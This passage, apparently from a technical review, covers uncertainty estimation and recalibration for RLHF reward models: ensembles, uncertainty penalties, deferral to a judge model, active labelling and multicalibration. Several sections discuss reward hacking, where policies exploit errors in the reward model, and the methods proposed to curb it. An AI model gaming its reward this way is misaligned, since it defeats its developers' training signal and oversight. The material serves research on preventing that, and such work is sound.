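The simplified version overstates how much the data have settled, especially for lopsided preferences, but it still distinguishes a prompt with one comparison from a prompt with a thousand. It doesn't use the labels, so a prompt with 1,000 comparisons gets a u of 0.03 even if annotators split evenly. This is correct, because more data would not change the split.

Arbitrary constants cause trouble here too. A feature that encodes only the prompt's topic has the same value for both answers, so it cancels out of every d and H never grows in its direction. As a result, a single answer's score can have a large u even on the most common topic in the dataset. The uncertainty of a margin avoids this problem because it replaces z with the difference between the two answers' features, which also cancels the topic.

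### When a rare prompt looks like a common one

Suppose there are two features, one for ordinary event planning and one for the customs of an unfamiliar religion. After 1,000 comparisons that differ only in the planning feature, an answer with only that feature has an uncertainty u of 0.03, and an answer with only the religious feature has a u of 1. Now suppose the language model represents an answer about a funeral in that religion almost entirely as event planning, with values of 0.995 on the planning feature and 0.1 on the religious one. This answer's u is 0.10, which is a tenth of what it should be, because no comparison has tested what is unusual about the answer.

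The score also fails, because the model scores the answer as if it were ordinary planning, giving a confident score with a low u. All the heads in an ensemble use the same frozen features, so they may all make the same mistake. Adapters can change the features, but they start from the same language model.

Xu and colleagues use a method called SNGP to try to prevent this. It constrains the network's layers so that different inputs have features some distance apart, then measures how far a new pair lies from the training pairs. But distance alone doesn't guarantee that the features capture the difference that matters, and Xu and colleagues didn't test how often rare prompts look like common ones to the network.

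### Comparing the methods

*RewardUQ*, ETH Zurich's broad comparison of these methods, tested an ensemble of 20 heads, an ensemble of 8 adapters, dropout with 20 random masks and a Bayesian last layer. The dropout version used the implicit reward of a policy trained directly on comparisons. The study started from general Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and from Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion that their developers had already tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. It tested the adapter and dropout methods only up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute they require. The training sets were UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), a Skywork dataset (77,000) and the Tulu 3 dataset (273,000). All tests used RewardBench.

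Each method gives every answer an interval, its score plus or minus a multiple of u. In the framework, a ranking is confident if the two answers' intervals don't overlap, which is different from having a high preference probability. For example, scores of 2 and 1 with intervals of ±0.4 give a confident ranking, but the implied probability that the first answer is preferred is only 73%.

The measure closest to the subject here is the confident-and-wrong rate, the share of all pairs that the model ranks wrongly with intervals that don't overlap. Suppose a model ranks 800 of 1,000 pairs correctly, 500 of them confidently, and ranks 200 wrongly, 40 of them confidently. Its confident-and-wrong rate is 4%. About 7% of its confident rankings are wrong, compared with 35% of the others, so the intervals are useful. *RewardUQ* combines these counts into a ranking score:

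score = 500 / (800 + 0.2 × 200) − 40 / (200 + 0.2 × 800) = 0.48

Doubling the number of confident mistakes would lower it to 0.37.

The Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it on UltraFeedback. The choice and size of the starting model mattered most. Methods with frozen features did much better when they started from a model already tuned for reward modelling, and did worse than adapters and dropout when they started from a general language model. This fits the funeral example, since u can be no better than the features it is computed from.

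A tuned starting model also makes u harder to interpret. The matrix H counts only the comparisons used to fit the last layer, not the 26 million that shaped the features. If a kind of prompt were common in the earlier data but rare in the later data, or the reverse, the formula would account for only the later data.

Larger models brought diminishing returns. Their rate of confident but wrong rankings fell more slowly than their rate of confident and correct rankings rose, which the paper attributes to greater overconfidence in large models. In the calibration plots, the small models mostly gave probabilities near one half and were slightly overconfident otherwise.

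The expected calibration error (ECE) of the predictions was typically below 0.10. For the bounds, the framework counts only how far the observed frequency falls outside them. If the upper bound on a preference is 80% and the preference holds 85% of the time, the error is 5 points, but an upper bound of 95% has no error. This error was typically below 0.04, although it was much higher for the ensemble of heads on the general 32-billion-parameter model. A low error is weak evidence that the bounds are good, because bounds of 0% and 100% on every pair would have zero error.

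*RewardUQ* doesn't break its results down by how often similar prompts occurred in training. It also leaves out reinforcement learning to separate the quality of the estimates from everything else that affects a training run.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, asked a simpler question, whether a model's errors are smaller where its uncertainty is low. Their models predicted ratings of single answers. For each method, they kept the half of the test data with the lowest uncertainty and measured the average squared error:

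| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.61 | 1.48 | 0.17 |
| Dropout | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| Ensemble | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Their method, UARM | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.01 |

UARM predicts several quantiles of the rating, such as the value that 10% of ratings fall below, and then widens or narrows the interval between them until it covers 90% of the ratings in a held-out calibration set. This step, called conformal prediction, guarantees 90% coverage on average for new data from the same source. But the intervals could miss every rating in 2% of the data and still reach 90% overall. Pan and colleagues also prove coverage for each individual input, but only in the limit of unlimited data and accurate quantiles, which rare prompts lack.

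### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

The most direct use of u is to subtract a multiple of it from the score before training a policy. In the earlier example with three answers, the third was worthless but had a score of 6, and training raised its share of the output from 1% to 69%. Suppose its u is 2, and the u of the other answers is near zero. Subtracting 1.5u leaves a score of 3, and subtracting 3u leaves 0. The table also shows what happens if the answer really is worth 6:

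| Subtracted from answer 3 | Probability of answer 3 | Average true reward if it is worth 0 | Average true reward if it is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 0.23 | 4.35 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.66 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 0.5% | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Penalizing uncertain answers prevents the harm from a worthless answer but also loses most of the benefit of an excellent one. Both answers have the same uncertainty, so it can't help a developer choose between them. The penalty will often fall on good answers to unusual prompts. For example, if the best reply to a blind user is plain prose but the training data mostly contained tables, the penalty may push the policy back to a table. The policy then rarely writes the unusual answer, so annotators rarely see it and its uncertainty u stays high.

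The penalty may also do nothing on rare prompts. If every answer to a prompt has the same uncertainty u, the penalty lowers all the scores equally, so a margin of 3 stays at 3, however little data supports it. Shrinking the margin helps in this case, and Xu and colleagues do this by dividing it by √(1 + cv), where v is the estimated variance of the margin and c is a constant. If the divisor is 1.45, a margin of 3 becomes 2.07, and the confidence drops from 95% to 89%. Shrinking therefore suits prompts on which every answer is unfamiliar, while penalties suit rare answers that compete with familiar ones.

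Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive how large a penalty should be. They imagine an adversary who replaces the believed distribution of an answer's reward with a worse one, but pays β times the KL divergence between the two. The worst case is

effective reward = −β × log(average of exp(−r/β))

with the average taken over the ensemble. When β is very large, this is the mean of the members' scores. When β approaches zero, it is the lowest score. If the rewards are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus u²/(2β), so the penalty grows with the square of the uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues set β to the coefficient of the KL penalty in training, for simplicity, and note that the two could differ.

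The normal approximation can go badly wrong if a few members dissent. Take ten members, of which eight score an answer at 4 and two at −2:

| β | Exact effective reward | Mean minus u²/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.25 | −1.6 | −10.0 |

At β = 0.25, the approximation gives a reward far below any ensemble member's estimate. In a purely theoretical paper, Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as a default, because small ensembles estimate the finer shape of the distribution poorly. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of 71% with five members.

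*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a penalty with the same form as u, but computes its matrix from the starting policy's answers instead of the comparisons. The penalty therefore measures how unusual an answer is for that policy. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) also includes reward uncertainty in policy optimisation, and estimates it with ensembles or by prompting a language model.

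Pan and colleagues adapt the idea to GRPO's standardised scores. Their example has four answers to a request for a brief tip, including a concise, useful one that scores 8 and a bloated one that scores 20. The group's average is 9, so GRPO slightly discourages the useful answer (−0.15) and strongly encourages the bloated one (+1.66). UARM multiplies each value by a weight that approaches zero as the answer's interval widens, which would remove the push towards the bloated answer. But it still compares every answer with the unweighted average of 9, so training would still discourage the useful one. The paper's abstract reports less reward hacking, but the experiments tested only the prediction of ratings and did not train a policy.

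Evidence from policy training comes from simpler settings. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) reduced the reward in proportion to disagreement within an ensemble and disagreement among simulated annotators. Reward hacking fell by up to 93.6% across grid worlds and simulated robots. The method assumes that rewards are most wrong where uncertainty is high. Applied to language models, it would also reduce the reward for answers merely because people disagree about them, which would be a poor way to handle disputes over length or taste.

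### Errors that every member shares

Ensemble members can make the same mistakes because they learn from much the same data and usually start from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues raised this objection in 2024, concluding in their paper's title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". According to Hahami and colleagues, Eisenstein's team also found that taking the lowest score can do worse than taking the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike.

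A short calculation shows how much disagreement can understate the error. Suppose each member's error has standard deviation s, and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. For K members,

typical disagreement = s√(1 − ρ), typical error of the mean = s√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

If each ensemble member's error has standard deviation s and the members' errors have a correlation of 0.8, five members disagree by about 0.45s, while the error of their mean is about twice that, at 0.92s. Adding members barely helps, because even an unlimited number would leave an error of 0.89s. Ensembles are therefore better at detecting scores that depend on a few lucky labels than mistakes carried over from common prompts.

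Keeping the policy close to familiar behaviour might seem a safer form of caution. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that it can backfire. They trained a 14-billion-parameter policy directly on comparisons at three strengths of a coefficient that holds it near its starting point. They then trained each version further against the average score of three small reward models, while tracking its accuracy on school maths problems. Their measure of damage adds up the periods in which the reward rose by more than the accuracy did, each relative to its starting value:

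| Strength of the coefficient | Damage | Disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The most conservative start had the worst outcome, but the evidence is weak. Three runs would fall in this order by chance one time in six, and the paper reports no repeats. The same coefficient also strengthened the penalty in the later training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the conservative start. The damage measure is also fragile. In the least conservative run, the gap between reward and accuracy reached about −3 million, which could happen if the starting accuracy was zero and the calculation divided by a tiny constant.

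Sahoo and colleagues attribute the effect to a loss of variety in the conservative policy's answers, but their measure of variety was almost identical in all three versions (0.81 to 0.82), and the proof in their appendix implies the opposite trend. The reward models disagreed more about the conservative policy's answers even though these were slightly closer to the reward models' training data, so in this experiment being closer to the training data did not mean lower uncertainty.

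The study also tested a different kind of caution from an uncertainty penalty. The coefficient discourages all change, even towards answers that the reward models judge reliably, and the researchers never subtracted the disagreement from the reward. The result is a reason to test conservative training before relying on it, but it isn't evidence against uncertainty penalties.

### Asking a stronger judge or a person

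A developer can leave the score alone and get a second opinion where u is high. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters on 6,766 comparisons. It reads both answers at once and predicts the margin directly, which avoids the problem of arbitrary constants. When the uncertainty exceeded a threshold, they passed the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger language model that reasons before it gives a verdict. For comparison, they also sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs:

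| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 11% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

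On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 42% of pairs to the judge gave most of the benefit of sending all of them. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, so comparing by number of calls somewhat overstates the method's advantage over random selection. But the method was also more accurate at equal running time. In about 540 seconds, it reached 90.6% accuracy by sending 24% of pairs, while random selection reached 89.1% by sending 42%.

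The advantage was smaller in reinforcement learning. With about 18% of comparisons sent to the judge, the trained policy won 29.8% of the time on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. It won 28.5% of the time with random selection and 28.1% with no judge. On another benchmark, MT-Bench, random selection did slightly better at one of the three thresholds.

Deferral helps only where the judge is better than the reward model. In the safety category of RM-Bench, the two were almost equally accurate (92.0% and 91.2%), so deferral changed little. For rare languages, a language model judge may be a sensible fallback, since Gureja and colleagues found that language model judges lost less performance outside English than reward models did.

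The procedure can also replace one overconfident margin with another. When the judge picks a winner, Xu and colleagues convert its verdict into a probability close to 1. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, DeepSeek-R1 was right 79% of the time. If the judge has that accuracy on a set of pairs, a calibrated margin would be about 1.3, while a probability of 99% implies 4.6. A developer could measure the judge's accuracy on the pairs that reach it and set the margin to match.

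Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators, but didn't try it. People are too slow to answer during most training runs, and even with the strictest threshold in Xu and colleagues' experiment, 7,668 comparisons went to the judge. It would be more practical to collect uncertain pairs, have people label them between runs and retrain the reward model. On a contested prompt, asking one more person just adds one more opinion, so pairs should be chosen for a high u rather than for a probability near one half.

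### Choosing what to label next

The same distinction matters when a developer has a fixed budget for labels. A common criterion for choosing which pairs to label is information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty about the reward model that a label would bring. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* calculates it as the uncertainty of the averaged prediction minus the average uncertainty of each model's prediction. In the earlier example, five of the ten reward models gave a probability of 0.9 and five gave 0.1, so a label on that pair would bring 0.53 bits of information. A label on the pair where all ten gave 0.5 would bring none. The paper's method estimates information gain by updating a small set of combined parameters after each label, and it matched or beat four other methods on simulated control tasks.

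Results with language models are mixed. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, had 30 language models answer each prompt, used an ensemble of heads to choose two of the answers, and asked a language model to label the pair. They then trained a new reward model on the resulting data, and separately fine-tuned a policy on it. The gains below are in percentage points over the untrained starting model:

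| Choice of the two answers | Reward model, RewardBench 2 | Policy, average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.8 | 4.6 |
| Most uncertain preference | 29.7 | 1.6 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 33.9 | 12.0 |
| Always the same large and small model | 10.0 | 13.7 |

Differences below 2 points on RewardBench 2 were treated as noise. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pair was no better than choosing at random for reward models, and it was clearly worse for policies. Choosing the pair with the largest plausible gap worked well for both. For policies, 5,000 to 10,000 such comparisons beat 60,000 random ones. Reward models needed about 40,000, a smaller reduction. Pairing the same two models every time produced an excellent policy but a poor reward model, probably because the answers lacked variety.

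*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues for nearly the opposite choice, reasoning that near-ties are the most ambiguous pairs and therefore the most informative. The formula for H suggests that both views can be partly right. A comparison adds p(1 − p) times the squared difference in features to H. The factor p(1 − p) is largest for a tie, but answers of very different quality usually also differ more in their features. With one feature, the product peaks at a margin of 2.4, or a preference of 92%, and such a pair adds about seven times as much as a pair with a margin of 0.5. With many features, the best pair would be two very different answers with similar scores.

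However, pairs with large gaps may be a poor way to fix overconfidence, because their labels are nearly unanimous and unanimous labels let margins grow without limit. Melikidze and colleagues measured accuracy, so their results don't show whether calibration improved or got worse.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) casts more doubt on active selection. Policies with up to 7 billion parameters were trained on comparisons of their own answers. Active selection chose the prompts on which the policy's output was most varied, then the pairs with the largest implicit margin. This brought little or no improvement over random choice and made each round of selection and training take about 20 times as long. It did help to prevent collapse in one small model, Gemma-2B. With one of the judges, random selection lowered that model's scores on general benchmarks by 9.6 points on average,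 with huge variation between runs, while active selection did not lower them. The selection criteria didn't include the reward model's uncertainty, so the results provide little evidence about labelling where u is high.

Neither study tested whether extra labels on rare prompts reduce overconfidence there. Melikidze and colleagues labelled one pair for every prompt and left the choice of prompts to later work. In the one-feature example, ten labels lower u from 1 to 0.30 on a kind of prompt that had none, but have almost no effect on one that already had 1,000. If the rare kind makes up one in 10,000 requests, a benchmark with a few thousand pairs will probably contain no examples of it, and selecting prompts at random will look as good as targeting rare ones.

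## Recalibration methods from long-tailed classification

If fresh labels show that a reward model is overconfident on some slice, a developer can shrink its margins there without retraining it. Many methods for doing this selectively come from long-tailed classification, where a few classes have most of the training examples. A standard test case, CIFAR-100-LT, has 100 classes of small photographs. In its most uneven version, the largest class has 500 training images and the smallest has 5. Researchers usually test on equal numbers of images from every class.

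A classifier gives each class c a score z_c and turns the scores into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c / T) / sum over all classes j of exp(z_j / T)

The constant T, called the temperature, is 1 during training. Temperature scaling keeps the trained network fixed and picks the T that gives the lowest loss on held-out data. A T above 1 lowers the network's confidence. With two classes, the formula becomes σ((z₁ − z₂)/T), which is the Bradley-Terry probability with the margin divided by T, so the same method works for reward models.

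### Corrections that depend on class size

Label-aware smoothing changes the training targets. Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Calibration for Long-Tailed Recognition*, train a network normally, freeze its features and then retrain the last layer. For an image of class y, the target is 1 − ε_y for that class, instead of the usual 1, and ε_y/(K − 1) for each of the other K − 1 classes. The best-fitting gap between the right class's score and the others is then finite:

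gap = log((K − 1)(1 − ε_y) / ε_y)

On CIFAR-100-LT, they set ε to 0.4 for the largest class and 0.1 for the smallest, which gives gaps of 5.0 and 6.8, so larger classes get a stronger correction. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.8%, compared with 20.2% when they instead gave rare classes more weight in the loss. The 4.8% comes from their full method, which includes two other techniques, so smoothing may not account for all of the improvement. On iNaturalist 2018, which has 8,142 classes, the full method overcorrected and made the network underconfident, with an ECE of 7.7%, compared with 1.8% for a simpler method.

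Islam, Seenivasan and colleagues (2021), in *Class-Distribution-Aware Calibration for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, adjust the temperature instead. They fit one temperature T to all the data and then give each class its own:

T_c = T + 0.1 × (images in class c / images in the largest class)

On CIFAR-100-LT, this gives temperatures from 2.02 for the smallest class to 2.11 for the largest.

Chen and Su (2023), in *Transfer Knowledge from Head to Tail*, point out that the held-out data for fitting a temperature is usually as long-tailed as the training data, while the test data is balanced. They fit a single temperature, but weight each held-out image by how much more likely it would be in balanced data. They have no balanced data, so they estimate these weights by modeling the features of each class as a normal distribution and moving the distribution of each rare class slightly towards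 those of similar common classes. For example, the distribution for the rare class "woman" moves mostly towards those for "girl" and "boy". Images from common classes get a weight of 1, and those from rare classes get between 0.3 and 5.

*Dual-Branch Temperature Scaling Calibration for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2023) addresses the problem that a temperature fitted to a handful of images may fit those images better than their class as a whole. It fits one temperature for each class and one for each band of similar confidence, then multiplies powers of the two together, as in a geometric mean. The results depend on the size of the smallest class. On the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10-LT, whose smallest class has 50 images, class temperatures alone reduced the ECE to 2.1%, compared with 7.5% for a single temperature. On CIFAR-100-LT, whose smallest class has 5 images, class temperatures alone did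 slightly worse than a single temperature (4.0% compared with 3.7%). Confidence-band temperatures alone did slightly better (3.5%), and the combination did best (2.6%).

Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, ignore the classes altogether. Their temperature is

T(x) = a × (1 − q(x)) + b

where q(x) is the share of held-out predictions that are no more confident than this one, and a and b are positive constants fitted to the held-out data. The least confident predictions get a temperature near a + b and the most confident get b. More flexible curves with up to ten segments did slightly worse on long-tailed data because they overfitted ranges with few examples.

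These are some of the results for the four temperature methods:

| Temperature depends on | Dataset | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, single temperature | ECE, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class size | CIFAR-100-LT | 32.8% | 3.7% | 2.8% |
| Nothing, but rare classes are reweighted | ImageNet-LT | 10.2% | 6.7% | 3.5% |
| Class and confidence band | CIFAR-100-LT | 32.8% | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| Rank of the confidence | CIFAR-100-LT | 45.8% | 40.5% | 2.3% |

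A single temperature produced most of the improvement in calibration that Islam and colleagues reported, but it hardly helped in Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments. This may be because Chakraborty and colleagues fitted the temperature to long-tailed held-out data, on which a network looks better calibrated than it will on a balanced test. But they fitted their own method to the same data, so its huge advantage is hard to explain. Their ImageNet-LT results also look doubtful, because four of the five calibration errors before correction are identical to those they report for ordinary ImageNet.

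### Why common classes can look more overconfident

Most of these papers report that networks are more overconfident about common classes than rare ones, so Islam and colleagues give common classes higher temperatures. This seems to contradict the idea that scarce data leads to overconfidence.

How well calibrated a network appears on a rare class can depend on whether we group images by what the network predicts or by what they show. Suppose we train a network on many photographs of cats and few of lynxes, then test it on 100 new photographs of each. It labels 98 of the cats and 60 of the lynxes "cat", with an average confidence of 90%. It labels the other 2 cats and 40 lynxes "lynx", with an average confidence of 70%.

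| Photographs | Confidence | Share right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "cat" | 90% | 62% | 28 points |
| Labelled "lynx" | 70% | 95% | −25 points |
| Actual cats | 90% | 98% | −8 points |
| Actual lynxes | 82% | 40% | 42 points |

The network is overconfident when it predicts the common class, but nearly all the photographs it gets wrong are of the rare animal, the lynx. Its overconfidence is therefore worst on photographs of lynxes, as we would expect from scarce data.

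This can happen even if training went perfectly. Suppose cats outnumber lynxes ten to one in training, and the network correctly learns that one kind of blurred photograph shows a cat 95% of the time (odds of 19 to 1). In a balanced test, lynxes are ten times as common relative to cats, so the odds drop to 1.9 to 1 and the right confidence is 66%. For a photograph that the network gives a 60% chance of showing a lynx, the right confidence rises to 94%. The network is now overconfident about cats and underconfident about lynxes, only because the mix of animals has changed.

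Zhong and colleagues add that training itself is a cause. The loss keeps falling as the weights for a class grow, and common classes have more examples to push their weights up, so their predicted probabilities end up closer to 1.

### What carries over to preference pairs

A preference pair has two possible labels, "the first answer is better" and "the second answer is better". Swapping the answers turns one label into the other, so neither is rare. If a developer enters every pair in both orders, as Shen and colleagues did when they measured calibration, each label makes up exactly half of the data.

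Corrections for class frequency therefore have no imbalance to correct. Islam and colleagues' formula adds 0.1 to both temperatures. Label-aware smoothing applies the same ε to both labels, so it becomes ordinary label smoothing. The class temperatures in the dual-branch method are equal by symmetry, which leaves only the temperatures for confidence bands. The finding that predictions for common classes are more overconfident doesn't carry over either, because it is about labels.

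In preference data, some prompts and answers are rare, so a correction has to depend on the prompt and the answers. Chen and Su's weighting can be adapted to do this. They assume that a given input has the same chance of each label in the long-tailed data as in the balanced data, which suits preferences better than photographs. The assumption fails for the blurred photograph, because its chance of showing a lynx depends on how many lynxes there are. But if a developer collects more comparisons about funeral planning, annotators have no reason to judge any particular pair differently.

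Chakraborty and colleagues' method needs only the reward model's confidence, so it works on any reward model but can't distinguish rare prompts from common ones. It applies the same correction to two pairs with 90% confidence, even if rankings at that confidence are right 90% of the time in one pair's slice and 65% of the time in the other's.

Preference labels can become unequally common if we describe them by the answers' content instead of their position. Suppose the longer answer wins 70% of comparisons in the training data but only 30% on a rare kind of request. "The longer answer is better" is then the common label, and the reward model may be too confident when it applies that label to the rare requests. The right correction would be to lower the longer answer's score on those requests. Dividing the margin by a temperature would only make the model less confident in the same choice.

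### One temperature per slice

The simplest correction by input is a separate temperature for each slice. Suppose that a reward model has 80% confidence on every pair in a common slice and is right on 78% of them. On a rare slice, which makes up 1% of the data, it has 90% confidence and is right on 65%. The temperature that fixes a slice is the margin it has divided by the margin it should have:

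- Common slice: log(0.80/0.20) / log(0.78/0.22) = 1.39 / 1.27 = 1.1
- Rare slice: log(0.90/0.10) / log(0.65/0.35) = 2.20 / 0.62 = 3.5

The table compares this with fitting a single temperature to both slices:

| Correction | Confidence, common slice (78% right) | Confidence, rare slice (65% right) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 90% |
| One temperature (1.1) | 78% | 88% |
| One temperature, with both slices weighted equally (2.2) | 65% | 73% |
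| One temperature per slice (1.1 and 3.5) | 78% | 65% |

With a single temperature, the common slice determines the fit, and the rare slice remains overconfident by 23 points. The calibration report would look excellent because 99% of the pairs are now calibrated. Weighting the slices equally, an approach similar to Chen and Su's, makes the model underconfident on common prompts and still overconfident on rare ones.

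The rare slice's temperature is uncertain if labels are scarce. With 200 labelled pairs, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 58% to 72%, which corresponds to temperatures between 6.5 and 2.4. A developer could use the idea behind the dual-branch method and combine the slice's own temperature with the pooled one. The geometric mean of these two temperatures, 3.5 and 1.1, is about 2, which would lower the rare slice's confidence to 75%. With more labels, the slice's own temperature should get more weight.

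*Labels have Human Values* (2026) proposes something similar for preference data, although its purpose is to model conflicting values. Its Bradley-Terry model has a learnable temperature for each group of annotations that reflect similar values, and averages the temperatures if an annotation belongs to several groups. The model learns the temperatures together with the scores, so a high temperature doesn't measure overconfidence the way a temperature fitted afterwards does.

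### Overlapping slices and multicalibration

Using a separate temperature for each slice becomes awkward when slices overlap. A request for role play in Tamil belongs to both the Tamil slice and the role-play slice, which may need different corrections. A single temperature also rescales every pair in a slice by the same factor, even if the model is overconfident on some pairs and underconfident on others.

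Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced a stricter standard, multicalibration, to make predictions about people fairer. They describe a bank that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. If most members of a poor community are unlikely to repay, the bank could give everyone there the community's average probability. Its predictions would be calibrated for the community as a whole but would harm the members who would have repaid. Multicalibration therefore requires calibration on every group in a large collection, which can include "qualified members of this community". For a reward model, the condition is that for every slice S and every confidence level v,

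|v − share right among the pairs in S with confidence v| ≤ α

where α is a tolerance. The slices can overlap freely, but the guarantee covers only slices above a minimum size.

The standard way to reach this goal is to correct one piece at a time. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* gives a version with these steps:

1. For every combination of a slice and a confidence level, compare the confidence with the share right.
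2. Pick the combination with the largest value of (share of the data) × (gap)².
3. Replace the confidence of those pairs with the share right.
4. Repeat until every slice is within the tolerance.

Here is an invented example in which all pairs start at 80% confidence. At first, 62% of the rankings on Tamil pairs are right and 68% of those on role-play pairs:

| Pairs | Number | Share right | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
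|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil, not role play | 60 | 70% | 62% | 62% | 70% |
| Role play, not Tamil | 60 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Both | 40 | 50% | 62% | 50% | 50% |

The first correction sets the confidence for all Tamil pairs to 62%. Among role-play pairs that now have 62% confidence, only half of the rankings are right, so the second correction lowers those pairs to 50%. The other Tamil pairs are still at 62%, which is too low, so the third correction raises them to 70%. These corrections show that the problem is mostly in Tamil role play, although nobody defined a slice for it.

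Each correction lowers the Brier score by exactly the quantity in step 2, so the procedure can't cycle. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that multicalibration need not reduce overall accuracy, measured by the predictions' squared distance from the true probabilities. Real confidences are rarely identical, so their algorithm first sorts them into narrow bins. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) explains that bins of width λ can add up to λ to the final error.

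Multicalibration gives a weaker guarantee for rare slices than for common ones. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors*, the permitted squared error for a slice is the tolerance divided by the slice's share of the data. A tolerance that allows a typical error of 2 points on the whole dataset therefore allows 20 points on a slice that makes up 1% of it. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) describes the same problem and also reports the ECE of the worst group, calculated within that group. A developer who cares about rare prompts has to set a tolerance strict enough for the smallest slice, which requires more labels. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026), the number of labels needed grows with the cube of the precision, so halving the error takes about eight times as many.

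The choice of slices matters as much as the procedure. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors* predicted whether answers by the language model Qwen3-8B were correct, and corrected the predictions by topic. After this correction, computer-security questions with 70 to 80% confidence had an average confidence of 76% and an accuracy of 75%. But accuracy was only 50% when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, and 91% otherwise. Adding slices based on such features of the reasoning reduced the Brier score by a further 4.5 to 15%, depending on the benchmark. A reward model that writes out its reasoning before scoring would allow the same kind of slice.

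### Finding the groups automatically

Few developers could list all the groups of inputs that matter. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers at Meta often struggled to define such groups, so it introduces a method that needs only a list of features. For a reward model, these features might be the language, the number of similar training prompts and the difference in length between the two answers.

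MCGrad uses gradient-boosted decision trees, which are many small trees added together, each correcting what the earlier ones got wrong. A tree divides the data with yes-or-no questions such as "Is the prompt in Tamil?" and "Does it have fewer than 10 near neighbours?" Every path through the tree then defines a group. The trees also receive the current prediction as a feature, so a group can be "Tamil prompts with confidence above 85%". Each round updates the log-odds F of the prediction:

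F_new = θ × (F_old + correction from the trees)

where θ is a constant close to 1 that speeds up training. Correcting some groups can disturb others, so the next round starts again from the new predictions. Training stops when the loss on held-out data no longer falls. If even the first round would raise that loss, MCGrad leaves the original predictions alone.

Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 datasets covering topics such as income, employment and credit. They measured the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any of many automatically generated groups. MCGrad reduced it by 56% on average, compared with 12% for the method in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025), which also uses trees but needs the groups in advance. When the test covered only groups that people had defined beforehand, the reductions were similar,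 at 54% and 51%. In live tests at Meta, MCGrad beat the usual correction, which fits a slope and an intercept to the log-odds, on 24 of 27 models.

The benefit was largest on big datasets. MCGrad reduced the error by 93% on a dataset of 3.2 million people, but by only 4% on one of 30,000 and 3% on one of 11,000. The gains on the smaller datasets may be small partly because there was less error to correct. *Discretization-free Multicalibration* also found a dataset on which the uncorrected model was already close to multicalibrated.

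MCGrad's default settings would make it hard to correct rare slices separately. To prevent overfitting, MCGrad doesn't let a tree split off a group with fewer than 160 examples, or one in which the sum of p(1 − p) is below 20. At 90% confidence, each pair adds 0.09 to that sum, so a group needs about 220 labelled pairs. At 95%, it needs about 420. The more confident the reward model is on a slice, the more labels MCGrad needs before it can correct that slice separately. A developer could lower these limits, at the risk of fitting noise.

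Tax and colleagues built MCGrad for yes-or-no outcomes, which suits preference pairs, but they didn't test it on text. They also warn that it can do harm when the data change after fitting, which is a concern for reward models because reinforcement learning keeps changing the answers they score.

### What rescaling does to optimisation

Temperature scaling divides a reward model's margins by a positive temperature, which never changes their sign, so best-of-N sampling still picks the same answers, including those the model overrates. It also can't bring confidence below 50%. The reward model that Peng and colleagues trained on uncorrected refusal labels was right on only 28.5% of dangerous requests, so even an infinite temperature would leave it overconfident there. Correcting the rankings takes a different method, such as retraining with more weight on rare pairs.

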